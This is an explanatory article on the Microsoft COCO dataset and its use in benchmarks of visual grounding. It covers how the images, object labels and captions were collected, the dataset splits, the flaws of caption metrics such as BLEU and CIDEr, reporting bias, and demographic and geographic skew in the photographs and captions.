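# Microsoft COCO captions as a source for benchmarks of visual grounding

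## What COCO contains and how its captions were written

Microsoft Common Objects in Context (COCO) is a collection of everyday photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Crowd workers outlined the objects in the photographs and wrote five short English captions for each photograph. Computer-vision researchers released the first half of the collection in 2014, mainly to train and test programs that find objects in cluttered scenes. Researchers now also use the captions to build tests for vision-and-language models, which take both images and text.

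Some of these models return a score for how well an image and a sentence match. Others generate text, such as a description or the answer to a question. In a text-generating model, a visual encoder usually turns the image into lists of numbers, a connector maps those into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the output (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025, *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*). A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key, so anyone can run a model on it and compare its results with those of other models. Many benchmarks made from COCO are meant to show whether a model's handling of words depends on what the picture shows, a connection researchers call grounding.

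*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the five captions and the object labels for a COCO photograph of people loading a vehicle in an underground car park. One worker wrote "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV." Another left out the people and wrote "Luggage surrounds a vehicle in an underground parking area". A third called the vehicle a van. The labels give a category name and the corners of a bounding box for each of 12 objects: three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, four cars and a bicycle. The bicycle takes up less than a twentieth of the picture's width, and none of the five workers mentioned it.

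"Grounding" has two senses in this literature. In the broad sense, a model grounds language if it connects words to what an image shows. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) uses the word this way. It tests whether a model can tell a true caption from a foil, a version made false by changing a word or phrase. For the car park image, the foil might be the sentence about the SUV with "SUV" changed to "boat". In the narrow sense, grounding means pointing to the region that a phrase names. Given "the black vehicle", a model would have to return a box that runs from about a quarter to about four-fifths of the way across the picture. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit note that older work restricted this task to phrases describing exactly one thing. They extend it to questions and instructions, but their definition still centres on locating things.

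Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite research in which training models to locate objects did not make them invent fewer objects in their answers and captions. COCO's captions don't record where objects are in the image, so a benchmark made from the captions alone can only test grounding in the broad sense.

### Collecting the photographs

For *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) wanted photographs of several objects in their natural surroundings. A web search for "bike" tends to return what they call iconic pictures, which show a bicycle in profile, centred and unobstructed. They argue that the recognition programs of the time coped well with such pictures but badly with bicycles half hidden in the background of a street.

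The researchers first listed the kinds of things to look for. They drew 272 candidates from an earlier dataset, from frequent words for visible objects, and from children aged four to eight, who were asked to name everything they saw indoors and outdoors. The researchers voted on the candidates by how common, useful and varied they were, dropped those for which 5,000 examples would be hard to find, and settled on 91. All are countable things such as dogs and chairs, because the researchers left out sky, grass and other "stuff" without clear boundaries.

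The team then searched Flickr for pairs of objects. A search for "dog" mostly finds portraits of dogs, whereas "dog + car" finds scenes that usually contain other listed objects too. They also paired objects with 40 types of scene, half indoor and half outdoor. Crowd workers looked through the results in grids of 128 and removed iconic or invalid pictures. To limit repetition, the team used at most five photographs taken by the same person within a short period.

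The resulting 328,000 images show an average of 7.7 labelled objects from 3.5 categories each. Only 10% show a single category, compared with more than 60% in the older collections ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. COCO is therefore a deliberately crowded selection from Flickr, not a random sample. Each image had to appear in a search using words from a fixed list, and most also had to show more than what was searched for.

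### Labelling the objects

Lin and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Eight workers looked at each image and marked the categories present. The researchers grouped the 91 categories into 11 families to avoid asking about each one separately, so a worker who saw no animal could skip cats and dogs together. A category moved to the next stage if even one worker had marked it. Eight workers then each put a cross on every instance of the category they could find, up to ten. A single worker traced the outline of each instance, and three others judged the tracing. If any of them objected, two more voted, and the researchers kept the outline only if it got four votes out of five. In dense crowds, workers outlined 10 to 15 instances and painted over the rest as one region. The labelling took more than 70,000 hours of work.

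The labels are fairly complete because a category needs a mark from only one of the eight workers. If each worker has at least a 50% chance of noticing an object, and their errors are independent, the probability that all eight miss it is at most $0.5^8$, about 0.4%. Lin and colleagues estimate, from how coverage rose as they added workers, that eight people find over 99% of the categories that survive the later checks. A missing label is therefore good evidence that an image contains nothing of that category, though the researchers found that even experts often disagree about what is present.

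Other errors get through. In the car-park image, the corners of a backpack's box and a suitcase's box differ by at most 0.3% of the picture's width or height, so workers probably labelled a single bag twice. Liu and colleagues gave the captions and boxes, without the picture, to a text-only version of the language model GPT-4 and had it write a detailed description as training material for another model. The apparent duplicate carried over into that description, which mentions two backpacks and two suitcases.

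The number of categories causes regular confusion. The 2014 paper announces 91, and the review *Deep Learning Approaches on Image Captioning* (2022) still lists that figure. The released data has 80. Lin and colleagues collected no outlines for the other 11 and gave their reasons:

- hats, shoes and eyeglasses were too numerous;
- mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were ambiguous and hard to label;
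- workers confused plates with bowls, and desks with dining tables;
- blenders and hair brushes were too rare.

COCO's website lists 80 object categories and a separate set of 91 "stuff" categories. The 80 object categories are the ones that matter for writing test items. They don't include windows or hats, so test writers can't use the object labels to tell whether a picture contains either.

### Writing the captions

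Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, collected the sentences, again through Mechanical Turk. The worker saw an image, an empty text box and seven instructions, which in paraphrase were:

1. Cover every important part of the scene.
2. Do not open with "There is".
3. Leave out unimportant details.
4. Do not write about what may have happened earlier or may happen later.
5. Do not write about what a person in the picture might say.
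6. Give nobody a proper name.
7. Use at least eight words.

Most of these instructions limit workers to what a viewer can see. But the first and third let each worker decide what is important, and workers decide differently. For example, the documentation for *CocoCaptions* in the software library PyTorch includes five captions of one image as sample output. Four workers described a plane above a mountain, while the fifth wrote "A mountain view with a plume of smoke in the background", which is accurate but doesn't mention the plane.

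Workers also sometimes broke the rules. One caption for the car park image describes the vehicle as "being packed for a trip", a guess about the future that the fourth instruction forbids. In a caption for the mountain image, a worker typed "overheard" for "overhead", and the error remains. Chen and colleagues describe no step in which a second person compared a caption with its image, whereas at least three people judged every object outline. COCO captions are mostly true because paid workers wrote them while looking at the picture, but treating them as verified, as is common, overstates how well they were checked.

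Five workers captioned each image independently, and the researchers call this set c5. They also collected 40 captions for each of 5,000 randomly chosen test images, a set they call c40. They did this because programs that grade machine-written captions compare them with human-written reference captions, and many grading formulas agree better with human judges when they have more references. Later accounts sometimes overstate the size of c40. In the captioning survey *From Show to Tell*, Stefanini, Cornia and colleagues (2021) write that all 40,775 test images have 40 captions each, but the 35,775 images outside c40 have about five.

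### Counts, hidden captions and the Karpathy split

The table gives the official division of the 2014 images. Its last column shows how most researchers have since divided them again.

| Official part | Images | Captions | Captions public? | Place in the Karpathy split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 82,783 | 413,915 | Yes | Training |
| Validation | 40,504 | 202,520 | Yes | 5,000 validation, 5,000 test, 30,504 training |
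| Test | 40,775 | 379,249 | No | None |

Chen and colleagues state a total of 1,026,459 captions, which is the figure to cite as theirs, but it doesn't match their own counts. The three rows add up to 995,684. The researchers also collected one extra caption for each of the 40,775 test images, to measure how well one person's caption agrees with other people's. Adding those gives 1,036,459, exactly 10,000 more than the stated total, so the most likely explanation is a wrong digit.

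Chen and colleagues kept the test captions private to reduce the risk of overfitting, in which researchers tune their systems to the particular captions used for scoring. Anyone who wants an official score uploads machine-written captions to an evaluation server, which compares them with the hidden references and returns BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr scores. These metrics all reward shared wording. Each user gets a limited number of submissions.

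This arrangement suits a yearly contest better than daily research, and it is no help to someone who wants to turn captions into test items, since nobody can alter a sentence without reading it. Researchers needed test images with public captions. The division they adopted comes from Karpathy and Li (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, who needed it for a model that matches sentences with pictures. Their model represents each region $i$ of an image as a vector $v_i$ and each word $t$ of a sentence as a vector $s_t$, and scores image $k$ against sentence $l$ as

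$$S_{kl} = \sum_{t} \max_{i} \, v_i^{\top} s_t .$$

The model pairs each word with the region it fits best and adds up these fits to get the score. In training, it learns to score an image higher with its own caption than with other images' captions. To test the model, Karpathy and Li ranked a set of held-out images by their score with a given sentence and checked how high the image a worker had written it for ranked. They also ranked sentences for a given image. They set aside 5,000 COCO images for validation and 5,000 for testing.

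Other researchers copied the numbers and then the exact lists of images. The captioning study *KENGIC* (2023) gives the two usual reasons: the official test captions are not public, and earlier studies used the same division. Both held-out sets come from the official validation part. Researchers normally add the remaining 30,504 validation images to the training images, for a total of 113,287. The TensorFlow software library distributes these 30,504 images under the name "restval".

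This second division affects later benchmarks in two ways. Researchers who follow Karpathy and Li train on three-quarters of the official validation images, so a test drawn from the official validation part can consist largely of pictures on which a captioning model has trained. Lin and colleagues had also removed near-duplicates across the official parts and grouped photographs by photographer and date, to keep similar pictures in the same part. Dividing the validation part again can separate pictures that they had kept together.

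### Why benchmark builders reuse the corpus

Writing thousands of test items from scratch is expensive, and COCO already supplies most of what an item needs. Parcalabescu and colleagues report that building VALSE from existing captions and question-answer data let them avoid large-scale annotation of their own, though they still had people check every finished item.

A caption can be used as a true statement about its image, and changing one word in it produces a candidate false statement that differs in a known way. The image's other four captions help catch mistakes. For example, a benchmark builder might replace "van" with "SUV" in the car-park caption to make it false. But two other workers called the vehicle a sport utility vehicle, so the changed caption is probably more accurate than the original. The object labels provide a further check because workers produced them in a separate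 task with its own rules.

A benchmark can use COCO's images, captions or object labels. VALSE's existence items pair COCO images with sentences such as "There are no animals shown", which Parcalabescu and colleagues made from the questions and answers of another dataset, Visual7W. Its plurality items also use COCO's captions, changing "some flowers" to "exactly one flower", for example. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, and its correct answers come from COCO's object labels.

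A benchmark can use many more of COCO's images than its captions. Of VALSE's 6,795 items, 5,162 use COCO images, but only the 1,386 on plurality and spatial relations come directly from the COCO caption set. An unrepresentative choice of photographs could affect all 5,162 items, while the caption writers' habits, such as leaving out small things in the background, bear most directly on the 1,386.

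Labels and captions can also lead to opposite answers about the same picture. For example, a bicycle in a car park may be labelled but not mentioned in any of the five captions. If a test item asks whether there is a bicycle in the car park, "yes" is correct under an answer key made from the object labels but an invention under one made from the captions.

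## What captioners mention and what they leave out

Five workers captioned a COCO photograph of a car park, and none of them mentioned the bicycle in it. The instructions allowed this, since they asked only for the important parts of the scene and let workers judge what those were. So when a caption doesn't mention something, that thing may still be in the picture. Anyone who uses captions as an answer key needs to know how often captioners leave out visible things.

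### The chance that a worker uses a word

Chen and colleagues treated one caption of each image as a prediction and checked its words against the image's other captions. Workers used some words, such as "elephant", very consistently, and others, such as "bright", far less so. If an image showed an elephant, a worker was likely to write "elephant", since elephants are fairly rare in the collection and have no other common name.

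The researchers explained the pattern with a small model. Let $p$ be the probability that a worker uses a word when the thing it names is in the image, $q$ the proportion of images that contain the thing, and $k$ the number of reference captions. On average, $kpq$ of an image's references contain the word. Now one more worker writes a caption. If each reference that shares the word with the new caption counts as one match, the expected number of matches is $kp^2q$. The word counts as an error if the new caption contains it and no reference does, which happens with probability $qp(1-p)^k$. Recall is the number of matches divided by the number of references containing the word. Precision is the number of matches divided by matches plus errors:

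$$\text{recall} = \frac{kp^2q}{kpq} = p, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{kp^2q}{kp^2q + qp(1-p)^k} = \frac{pk}{pk + (1-p)^k}.$$

The proportion $q$ cancels out, so it makes no difference how common the thing is. With five references the formulas give:

| Chance of using the word ($p$, also the recall) | Precision | Chance that all five captions omit the word, $(1-p)^5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 0.999 | 0.001% |
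| 0.3 | 0.90 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 59% |

This model assumes that workers mention an object only when it is present, so every mention counted as an "error" is true. At $p = 0.1$, a correct mention of the object would have no match in the five references 59% of the time. With forty references, that would fall to 1.5%.

The last column also shows how strongly the omission of a word suggests that the object is absent. Suppose half the images in a set contain some object and $p$ is 0.1. If all five captions of an image omit the word, there is still a 37% chance that the object is there, from $0.59/(0.59+1)$. At $p = 0.3$ the chance is 14%, and at $p = 0.9$ it is about one in 100,000. Omission is therefore good evidence that an image contains no elephant, but poor evidence that there is no bicycle at the edge of the frame.

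Chen and colleagues plotted the curve for $k = 4$ against data for 1,000 words and found a close but imperfect fit. When they cut the number of references from four to one, precision fell and recall did not change, as the formulas predict.

The model is still too simple in ways that matter for answer keys. It gives a word the same $p$ in every image, though people mention a bicycle in the foreground far more often than one behind a row of cars. Suppose $p$ is 0.55 in half of the images with a bicycle and 0.05 in the other half. The average is still 0.3, but all five workers now omit the word in 40% of these images instead of 17%. Any variation in $p$ around the same average raises this figure, because $(1-p)^5$ is a convex function of $p$. Such variation also means that workers' choices aren't independent across images, because they all see the same picture and are more likely to omit an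 object that one of them has omitted.

The model also assumes that workers make no mistakes, but they sometimes name things that aren't there. Finally, $p$ describes a word, not an object. In the car-park captions, one worker wrote "van" and others wrote "SUV" or "vehicle", so most of the captions lack the word "van" although nobody overlooked the vehicle. Benchmark builders who search captions for an object therefore need a list of synonyms, or they will count the object as unmentioned in captions that use another word for it.

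In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) estimated how much a single caption leaves out that other workers mentioned. They took 5,000 COCO images and had the language model GPT-4o-mini merge each image's five captions into one. For one image, a worker had written only that three girls were playing a video game together. The merged caption adds that the girls are young, sit next to each other and are using a Nintendo Wii with wheels. The researchers then used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to rank all 5,000 images by how well they fitted each caption. The right image had an average rank of 26.8 for a single caption and 12.2 for the merged one.

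Padding the single caption with empty phrases worsened the rank to 34.2, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. A description that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the image itself did best, at 7.9, which suggests that even five workers together leave out details that would distinguish the image from others. Kapur and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP had probably seen COCO captions in training, but that would favour the original captions over the merged ones.

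### Scoring a person's caption as a model's

If people mention different things in different words, one person's caption won't match other people's closely. Chen and colleagues measured this by scoring an extra human-written caption for each test image as if a model had produced it. The extra captions scored 0.217 on BLEU-4 against five references and 0.471 against 40. On CIDEr-D, the version of CIDEr that the evaluation server uses, they scored 0.854 and 0.910.

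BLEU-4 measures the proportion of a caption's single words that occur in at least one reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers it if the captions are shorter than the references. A caption therefore has many more chances of a match with 40 references than with five. The human captions' score more than doubled in the second comparison, although the captions were no better.

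CIDEr-D compares a caption $c$ with each of $m$ references $s_j$ separately and averages the results, so extra references change it much less. For runs of $n$ words, the score is

$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(\ell(c)-\ell(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}} \cdot \frac{\min(g^n(c),\, g^n(s_j)) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert \, \lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

Here $g^n$ lists a sentence's runs of $n$ words, with more weight on runs that occur in the captions of few images. The minimum prevents a caption from scoring higher through repetition. The exponential factor penalises any difference in length $\ell$, with $\sigma = 6$ words. The final score is the average for $n$ from 1 to 4. A caption identical to all its references would score 10. Human captions score 0.854, so people are far from full agreement. Later papers usually multiply the score by 100, which makes the human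 score 85.4.

Neither formula uses the image. The references do carry information about it, because people wrote them while looking at it, so agreement with them is indirect evidence of grounding. It can mislead in both directions, though. Take the car-park caption "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV" and change the last word to "airplane". Ten of the 11 words still occur in the reference, as do nine of the ten pairs, eight of the nine triples and seven of the eight runs of four. BLEU-4 is then

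$$\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\tfrac{7}{11}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.89,$$

about four times what the human captions got. A true sentence about the bicycle would score zero unless it happened to share four words in a row with a reference. Chen and colleagues do warn that BLEU works poorly on single sentences, but averaging over thousands of images doesn't add a check against the pictures.

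CIDEr-D has a similar problem with objects that people seldom mention. If $p$ is 0.1, the word for the object appears in one reference in ten on average. A model that correctly names the object gains little and makes its caption longer.

### Long captions against short references

Machine captions have long scored higher than human captions on CIDEr. In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) scored both kinds of caption on the Karpathy test images. To score the human captions, they picked one at random for each image and compared it with the other four. They also computed CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a caption fits the image without reference captions.

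| Captions from | Average words | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.4 | 87.6 | 0.782 |
| Show and Tell (2015) | 9.1 | 97.2 | 0.715 |
| BLIP-2, tuned on COCO captions | 9.6 | 146.0 | 0.782 |
| InstructBLIP, asked to be brief | 10.2 | 142.2 | 0.786 |
| InstructBLIP, default prompt | 43.3 | 2.8 | 0.828 |
| LLaVA-1.5, asked to be brief | 14.5 | 69.6 | 0.785 |
| LLaVA-1.5, default prompt | 49.5 | 0.3 | 0.813 |

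Show and Tell, an early neural captioner, scores higher than people on CIDEr but clearly lower on CLIPScore. BLIP-2 scores two-thirds higher than people on CIDEr but only equals them on CLIPScore. The most likely reason is that a model trained on COCO captions learns the typical wording, while each person writes in their own way.

InstructBLIP provides the clearest evidence about length, because only the prompt changes while the model and images stay the same. Its score drops from 142.2 to 2.8, mostly because of the length penalty. Against a ten-word reference, a 20-word caption keeps a quarter of its score and a 30-word caption keeps 0.4%. Wording also matters. At 14.5 words, LLaVA-1.5 loses only about a fifth of its score to the penalty, yet it scores less than half as much as InstructBLIP does with its short captions.

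Newer models score no better when they write long captions. *X-Fusion*, a 2025 paper on adding images to language models, reports that InternVL's long captions get a CIDEr score of 0.00001 against COCO's references, and concludes that the metric doesn't suit long captions. *CoRe* (2026) presents a model that both describes and generates images. Its captions average 43 words and score 9.1, while people's captions score 89.3.

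Length doesn't fully explain the low score in that case, since keeping only the first sentence of each caption raised CIDEr-D to just 14.8. The captions also scored lower than people's on SPICE, a metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations named in the sentences, and 21.6% of them mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 3.5% of people's. A low CIDEr score for a long caption can thus reflect its style, its errors or both, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Being very short, by contrast, helps a caption's CIDEr score. In the same tests, captions from BLIP-base averaged 6.2 words and scored 94.4 on CIDEr-D, higher than people's, but only 17.5 on SPICE, compared with 21.2 for people's.

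A model can learn COCO's style from the captions alone. *Adjudicated Captioning* (Tran Thanh, Doan and colleagues, 2026) used a captioner trained on the text of COCO's captions without the pictures. Separate image-matching models, one of them tuned on COCO, steered it towards captions that fitted the image. It reached a CIDEr score of 117.6, 30 points above the human captions in the table. The two scores come from different studies, but such a large lead over people is probably due in large part to its use of COCO's typical phrasing.

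Recent models look much better when researchers compare meaning instead of wording. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) collected 20 new human descriptions for each of 100 COCO images and 100 film stills. They then measured how close in meaning nine models' descriptions and the remaining human ones came to the description that other workers had voted the best. On the film stills, which show complicated social situations, recent models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 came about as close as the best of the other human descriptions, and they did as well as on the simpler COCO scenes. But the prompt asked for a single sentence without irrelevant objects, so the result shows that these models can be selective on request, not how good their longer descriptions are.

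Several groups have proposed replacements for the old metrics. *VELA* (2025) uses a language model to judge long captions, and *MSD-Score* (2026) compares parts of the caption directly with parts of the image, on the grounds that correct captions often lose points for differing from a few reference captions. But *A Diagnostic Framework for Auditing Reference-Free Vision-Language Metrics* (Charles, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found on COCO validation images that CLIPScore, which uses no reference captions, tends to rise with caption length (a rank correlation of 0.21). This may explain some of the advantage of long captions in the table above.

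In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) made harmless changes to images from COCO and two other collections, then recomputed five metrics that use the image to score captions. Flipping a photograph vertically raised the scores by 6–8%, though people nearly always judged the caption equally good for both versions. In up to 37% of cases, changes like these could reverse the ranking of two captioning systems that were only 0.7% apart. A metric that uses the image therefore does not necessarily measure grounding.

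### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the gap between what is in a scene and what people choose to say about it, and it affects other texts as well as captions. "People murder", for example, is more common in text than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to mention. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that this bias leaves vision-and-language models without examples they need.

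Kamath and colleagues start from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that speakers try to give as much information as the occasion requires and no more. "A cat and a dog" is usually enough to describe a picture of the two. Writing that the cat is left of the dog adds a detail nobody asked for, and it is unclear whose left the writer means. Counting six cats takes more effort than writing "a group of cats" and seldom helps the reader. Nobody would mention that the picture contains no parrots unless someone had raised the subject. Kamath and colleagues therefore expected captions to contain little information about spatial relations, counts, negation, and what comes before or after.

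They searched four bodies of text for keywords of each kind, such as "left of", "seven", "not" and "before". They then checked samples of 100 matches by hand to see whether the word described something visible. The "under" in "jeans under $25", for instance, doesn't count as a spatial relation. The table gives their estimates of the percentage of texts with a genuine case of each kind.

| Text | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Before/after |
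|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LAION-2B, image descriptions from the web | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Training data of LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Training data of Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

COCO's captions contain far more spatial language and counting than LAION's web text, and hardly any negation or reference to other times. COCO's ban on describing the past or future probably partly explains why the captions rarely refer to other times. The search for spatial language covered only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", so it undercounts such language. For example, it would have missed a sample caption in the 2015 COCO paper that describes a bus "next to" a tall building.

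The study's evidence about scale comes from LAION, not COCO. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, which differed in size and in how much LAION data they had trained on. Each model had to pick the right caption for an image. Larger models and more data brought no improvement on spatial relations or on "before" and "after". Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would require several orders of magnitude more computation. Negation improved very slightly. The main models scored 12–13% on negation, where guessing would give 25%, because they ignored the word "not" and picked captions that named an attribute the object did have.

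Adding web captions translated from other languages didn't help much. In the one small model Kamath and colleagues tested, it raised the negation score from 11.5% to 15.5% but lowered the other three scores. They conclude that speakers of all languages omit the kinds of detail being tested, which is a lot to infer from a single model.

The paper's title also overstates its results. Increasing LLaVA-1.5 from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised its spatial score from 37.6% to 61.7%. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on spatial relations, 97.0% on before and after, 88.2% on counting and 64.7% on negation. OpenAI hasn't disclosed o1's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale, better data or a different training method produced these scores. The study includes no model newer than 2024. Its results are good evidence that more of the same web text doesn't teach these skills to models like CLIP,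 but weaker evidence about scale in general.

Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 random COCO images under four different sets of instructions. Under COCO's own instructions, 8 of the 100 captions contained a spatial relation, 23 a count, 2 a negation and 2 a reference to before or after. Under the instructions for PixMo, part of Molmo's training data, which call for counts and positions, spatial relations rose to 21 and counts to 43. Negations rose to 12, and references to before or after fell to 1. When the researchers asked for all four kinds of information, the figures were 14, 39, 52 and 44, in the same order. People can evidently supply this information about ordinary COCO photographs, but mostly don't unless asked.

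Each condition had only 100 captions, so small differences between conditions mean little. Even under COCO's instructions, the new captions included counts about twice as often as the original corpus does. The writers came from a different platform and were encouraged to write as much as they needed, so the experiment is a better guide to the effect of instructions than to COCO's exact rates.

Whether such captions would make better training data is mostly untested. Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect them on a large scale, so they instead fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. The extra counting examples came from an existing set of questions. Accuracy on counting rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data.

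Asking for longer captions has a different effect from asking for particular information. In a further test with 50 of the COCO images, people followed COCO's instructions but had to write at least 50 words. Spatial relations appeared in 10 of the 50 captions and counts in 25, each about twice as often as with the eight-word minimum. No caption contained a negation or a reference to before or after. At the estimated rate of 0.1%, COCO's 616,435 public captions include only about 600 genuine negations, so benchmark builders who want to test "no" and "not" have to write the sentences themselves or take them from another dataset.

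## Which people and places the corpus shows, and how it describes them

If a captioning model writes "man" for a woman on a motorcycle, the error may come from the photographs, the captions or the model. COCO may show far more men than women on motorcycles. Captioners may have written "man" when a helmet hid the rider's face. Or the model may have exaggerated a mild tendency in the captions it learned from. Studies of bias in COCO often confuse these causes, which need different remedies, such as new photographs for an unbalanced collection or different training for a model that exaggerates.

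### Who appears in the photographs

In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky audited the 40,504 official validation images. They kept only people whose bounding box covered at least 5,500 pixels, since gender and skin colour are hard to judge in smaller figures. That left 28,315 people in 15,762 images. For each person, three Mechanical Turk workers chose male, female or unsure, and a skin colour from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest) on the Fitzpatrick scale. The majority choice became the label. The researchers counted types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker.

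| Perceived as | Share of people | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Female | 23.7% | 21.0% |
| Lighter-skinned | 61.0% | 64.6% |
| Darker-skinned | 8.1% | 7.0% |

An image usually has the label of the largest person in it. The missing percentages mostly represent people the workers were unsure about or disagreed on. Men outnumber women two to one, and images of lighter-skinned people outnumber those of darker-skinned people nine to one. Only 226 images, 1.4% of the total, are labeled both "darker" and "female".

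These labels record how workers perceived the people in the photographs, not how those people identify. The workers were mostly white (77%) and male (63%), but two workers from different groups disagreed no more often than two from the same group.

*REVISE* (2020), which presents a tool for auditing image collections, reports that men in COCO appear more often on sports fields and near vehicles, while women appear more often indoors, near furniture and kitchen appliances. People with darker skin tend to be smaller in the picture and further from its centre, and they appear more often near vehicles and less often near furniture.

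### Where the photographs come from

COCO doesn't record where its pictures were taken, but Flickr has locations for some of them. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) mapped these locations in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* and compared the map with one of world population. COCO has far too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia for the number of people who live there.

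The published map has no percentages, but *REVISE* gives some for the located images that also have skin-colour labels. North America and Europe account for 85.5% of the images of lighter-skinned people and 58.2% of those of darker-skinned people. If located images have the same nine-to-one ratio of lighter-skinned to darker-skinned people as the rest, about 83% of them come from those two continents. Most of the darker-skinned people in COCO were therefore also photographed in North America or Europe.

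Much of this skew was already present on Flickr. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 4.2 million photographs with reliable locations from a collection of images posted on Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Of these, 12.1% were from Asia and 1.6% from Africa. Searching in English probably made both shares even smaller in COCO, because it misses pictures tagged only in another language. When DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for the same things in English and Hindi, they got visibly different pictures.

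### How captioners describe people

Captioners seldom mention race, especially when the person is white. Zhao and colleagues searched the training captions for racial terms and estimated that captioners used one for 0.54% of people who appeared Black and 0.03% of people who appeared white. More than a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race. A search for profanity, including slurs, found 1,691 instances, in about 0.4% of the captions.

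To test whether workers write differently about similar scenes, the researchers paired images of darker-skinned people with images of lighter-skinned people. They covered the people with a flat colour, compared what remained, and kept the closest 40% of pairs, 876 images in all. A classifier given only the covered images couldn't distinguish the two groups. A classifier given only the human captions scored 68.9, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The researchers had left racial terms in the captions, which explains part of this result, but a classifier limited to 100 common non-racial words still scored 61.8, with a margin of error of 3.8.

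Zhao and colleagues describe these pairs as differing only in skin colour. But the matching ignored everything the flat colour covered, including clothes, age and posture, and captioners may have been describing those. Captions of the two groups differ even when the backgrounds are similar, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of skin colour.

Captioners often state a person's gender when the picture doesn't show it clearly. An earlier team had used the captions to label COCO images by gender. An image counted as "man" if at least one caption used that word and none used "woman", and vice versa. Zhao and colleagues compared 5,413 of these labels with their own. The two sets contradicted each other in only 1.4% of cases, but in 32.3% the workers who made the new labels couldn't reliably assign a single gender, for example because the person was too small.

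*REVISE* concludes that captioners write "man" by default, because 77% of the caption-based labels are male in images where the person is tiny or face-detection software finds no face. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since 77% is close to the share in the whole collection, where caption-based labels give about three men for every woman, according to *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018).

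### What English captions leave out

The COCO captioners all wrote in English and worked through one platform. For the Japanese collection STAIR, about 2,100 people wrote new captions for the same images, five for each. Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, machine-translated the Japanese captions and compared them with the English ones. The Japanese captions mentioned clothing 2.1 times as often, parts of the body 1.5 times and mountains 1.4 times. The English captions mentioned pens and other writing tools 2.1 times as often, and buildings, furniture and kitchen utensils about 1.4 times.

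The instructions also differed, in that COCO's workers had to leave out unimportant details and STAIR's did not. This alone could explain why the Japanese captions mention more clothes. Berger and Ponti checked this against Crossmodal-3600, a collection of photographs from many countries whose captioners followed the same instructions in every language. The Japanese captions there mentioned clothing 3.8 times as often as the English ones. But Crossmodal-3600 had only two captioners per language, so the size of the difference may reflect their personal habits.

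*Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023), which also uses Crossmodal-3600, has the same weakness. Captions in one language named 2.98 different objects per image on average, and captions in three languages together named 4.35. But combining languages also combines captions from more people, which would raise the count anyway.

Differences between closely related languages seem smaller. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports that Dutch, German and English descriptions of another set of Flickr photographs were similar in many ways, though how specific workers were depended on their familiarity with the subject. Machine translation of COCO's captions, a common way to make tests in other languages, can't add what the English writers left out.

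### What captioning models add

Burns and colleagues showed in 2018 that a captioning model could make COCO's gender skew worse. They trained the Show and Tell model further on images with caption-based gender labels and checked its captions for gendered words. It used the wrong gender for 34.1% of the women and 4.2% of the men. Male words appeared in 40% of the human captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, and in 81% of the model's. Training it on equal numbers of men and women reduced the error for women only to 33.8%.

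Their remedy, Equalizer, adds two penalties during training. The first penalizes the model for giving "man" and "woman" different probabilities when the person in the picture is covered. The second penalizes it for failing to favour the right word when the person is visible. The error rate for women fell to 13.0%, and the rate for men stayed at about 4.6%. Some of the improvement came from using fewer gendered words, as the share of captions without one rose from about 20% to 30% for women and to 36% for men.

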